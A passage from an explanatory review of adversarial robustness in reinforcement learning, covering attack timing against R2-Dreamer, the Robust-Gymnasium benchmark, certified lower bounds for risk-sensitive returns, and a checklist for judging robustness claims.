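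Timing mattered a lot. The table shows how R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, scored on four tasks when the attacker lowered its estimated return. A score of 1 means a perfect return at every budget.

| Images attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.44 |
| First half of the run | 0.68 |
| Second half of the run | 0.74 |
| Every second image | 0.68 |
| Every fourth image | 0.89 |
| Every sixth image | 0.94 |

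Early attacks did more harm than late ones, partly because the agent carried its mistaken summary forward. Clean images let it recover if they came often enough. But the sparse attacks here came at regular intervals, and the Atari experiments mentioned in the first section showed that well-timed sparse attacks can do as much damage as constant ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested filters against an adaptive attack, which included the filter in its calculations. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered some of the lost return under ordinary attacks, but noticeably less under the adaptive attack. Adding noise gave little protection against ordinary attacks, so its protection fell only slightly under the adaptive one.

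### Robust-Gymnasium: many surfaces, mostly random interference

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest set of tests, with more than 60 tasks for robot arms, walking robots, robot teams and other agents. Testers can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the environment, separately or together, and choose how often to do so. The disturbance can be random noise, a deliberate attack, a change in the robot's body or a change in its surroundings.

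PPO and SAC lost return quickly on HalfCheetah as random noise grew, especially if they had trained without it. Methods designed for robustness also had trouble. OMPO, which is meant for changing physics, did much worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied. When a door's distance and handle height changed together, ATLA, which trains only against false readings, was less robust than RSC, which is built for such joint changes.

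These experiments with robust methods applied the interference during both training and testing. They therefore show more about how well an algorithm learns under interference than about how well a trained policy performs under new interference.

The most unusual attacker in Robust-Gymnasium is a language model that receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, then writes a false state to show the policy. It harmed PPO's performance on Ant more than uniform noise from the same range did. Uniform noise is a weak baseline, though, and the main experiments don't compare the language model with an attacker trained against the finished policy. Robust-Gymnasium is best used as a source of test conditions, and testers can add new attackers to it.

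### Certified bounds

Every attack gives an upper limit on a policy's worst-case return, because a stronger attacker might push the return lower. A certified bound gives a lower limit, so no attacker can push the return below it as long as the bound's assumptions hold.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, calculate such bounds for a score that penalises unpredictable returns:

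$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta G}\bigr]\approx\mathbb{E}[G]+\frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[G]$$

Here $G$ is the return and $\beta$ is negative. With $\beta=-0.1$, a return that averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10 counts as about 95.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy acts.
2. Work out how much a false reading can change what the policy sees. A shift of size $\epsilon$ moves the centre of the noise, but the old and new distributions still overlap. Their total variation distance is at most $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
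3. Find the lowest score over every distribution of runs within that distance of the unattacked one. This reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns.
4. Estimate the answer from sampled runs, and subtract enough to make it hold with 99 per cent confidence.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the shift grows, as a simplified example shows. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and average 0.9 without an attack, and ignore risk and sampling error. A distance of $t$ can lower the average by at most $t$. With $\sigma=0.05$, the noise level in Li and colleagues' Lunar Lander tests, a shift of 0.05 gives a distance of 0.38 and a guaranteed average of 0.52. The guaranteed average falls to 0.22 at a shift of 0.1 and to zero at 0.2. More noise would strengthen the guarantee but make the policy's observations less accurate.

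The guarantee applies only to the policy with noise added, so it no longer holds if the developer removes the noise before deployment. The budget covers the whole run, whereas most earlier tests limited the change to each reading. An attacker that shifts all eight of the lander's readings by 0.05 for 400 steps makes a total change of 2.8, measured as straight-line distance, while the largest certified budget is 1. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. Earlier work proved that this covers the worst case for ordinary expected return, but it is unproven here, so the bound may not hold against an attacker that interferes throughout the run.

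They report no returns under actual attacks, so we can't tell how far their bounds lie below measured performance. The gap could be large, because the third step includes distributions of runs that no false reading could produce. The bound behind SA-PPO's penalty is looser still. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found an error in its constant in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, but the correction only raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000 in the earlier example.

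Certified bounds are still useful for comparing policies under the same assumptions. Li and colleagues found that some risk aversion in training generally raised the bound, but too much lowered it again. In their machine-repair task, risk-averse policies repaired the machine when it was less worn, so a misread gauge was less likely to change the decision. The cart that brakes at 8.3 metres benefits from a similar margin for error.

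### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Which attacker produced the attacked return? | The attacker from training, or a fixed set of attacks |
| How hard did the testers look for a stronger one? | A handful of attackers with settings copied from another policy |
| What happens as the budget grows? | Only one budget, or a return that rises or never collapses |
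| How good is the clean return? | Percentages alone, with no ordinary policy for comparison |
| Did the attacker know about every filter and memory? | The attacker calculated its changes for the bare policy |
| Which surfaces did the testers attack? | The word "robust" with no surface named |
| How many separately trained policies did they test? | One policy, with different seeds only for the test runs |
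| Does the claim give the worst policy as well as the median? | An average over seeds, or the best seed |
| If there is a certificate, does it match the deployed system? | A different policy, budget or attacker in the assumptions |
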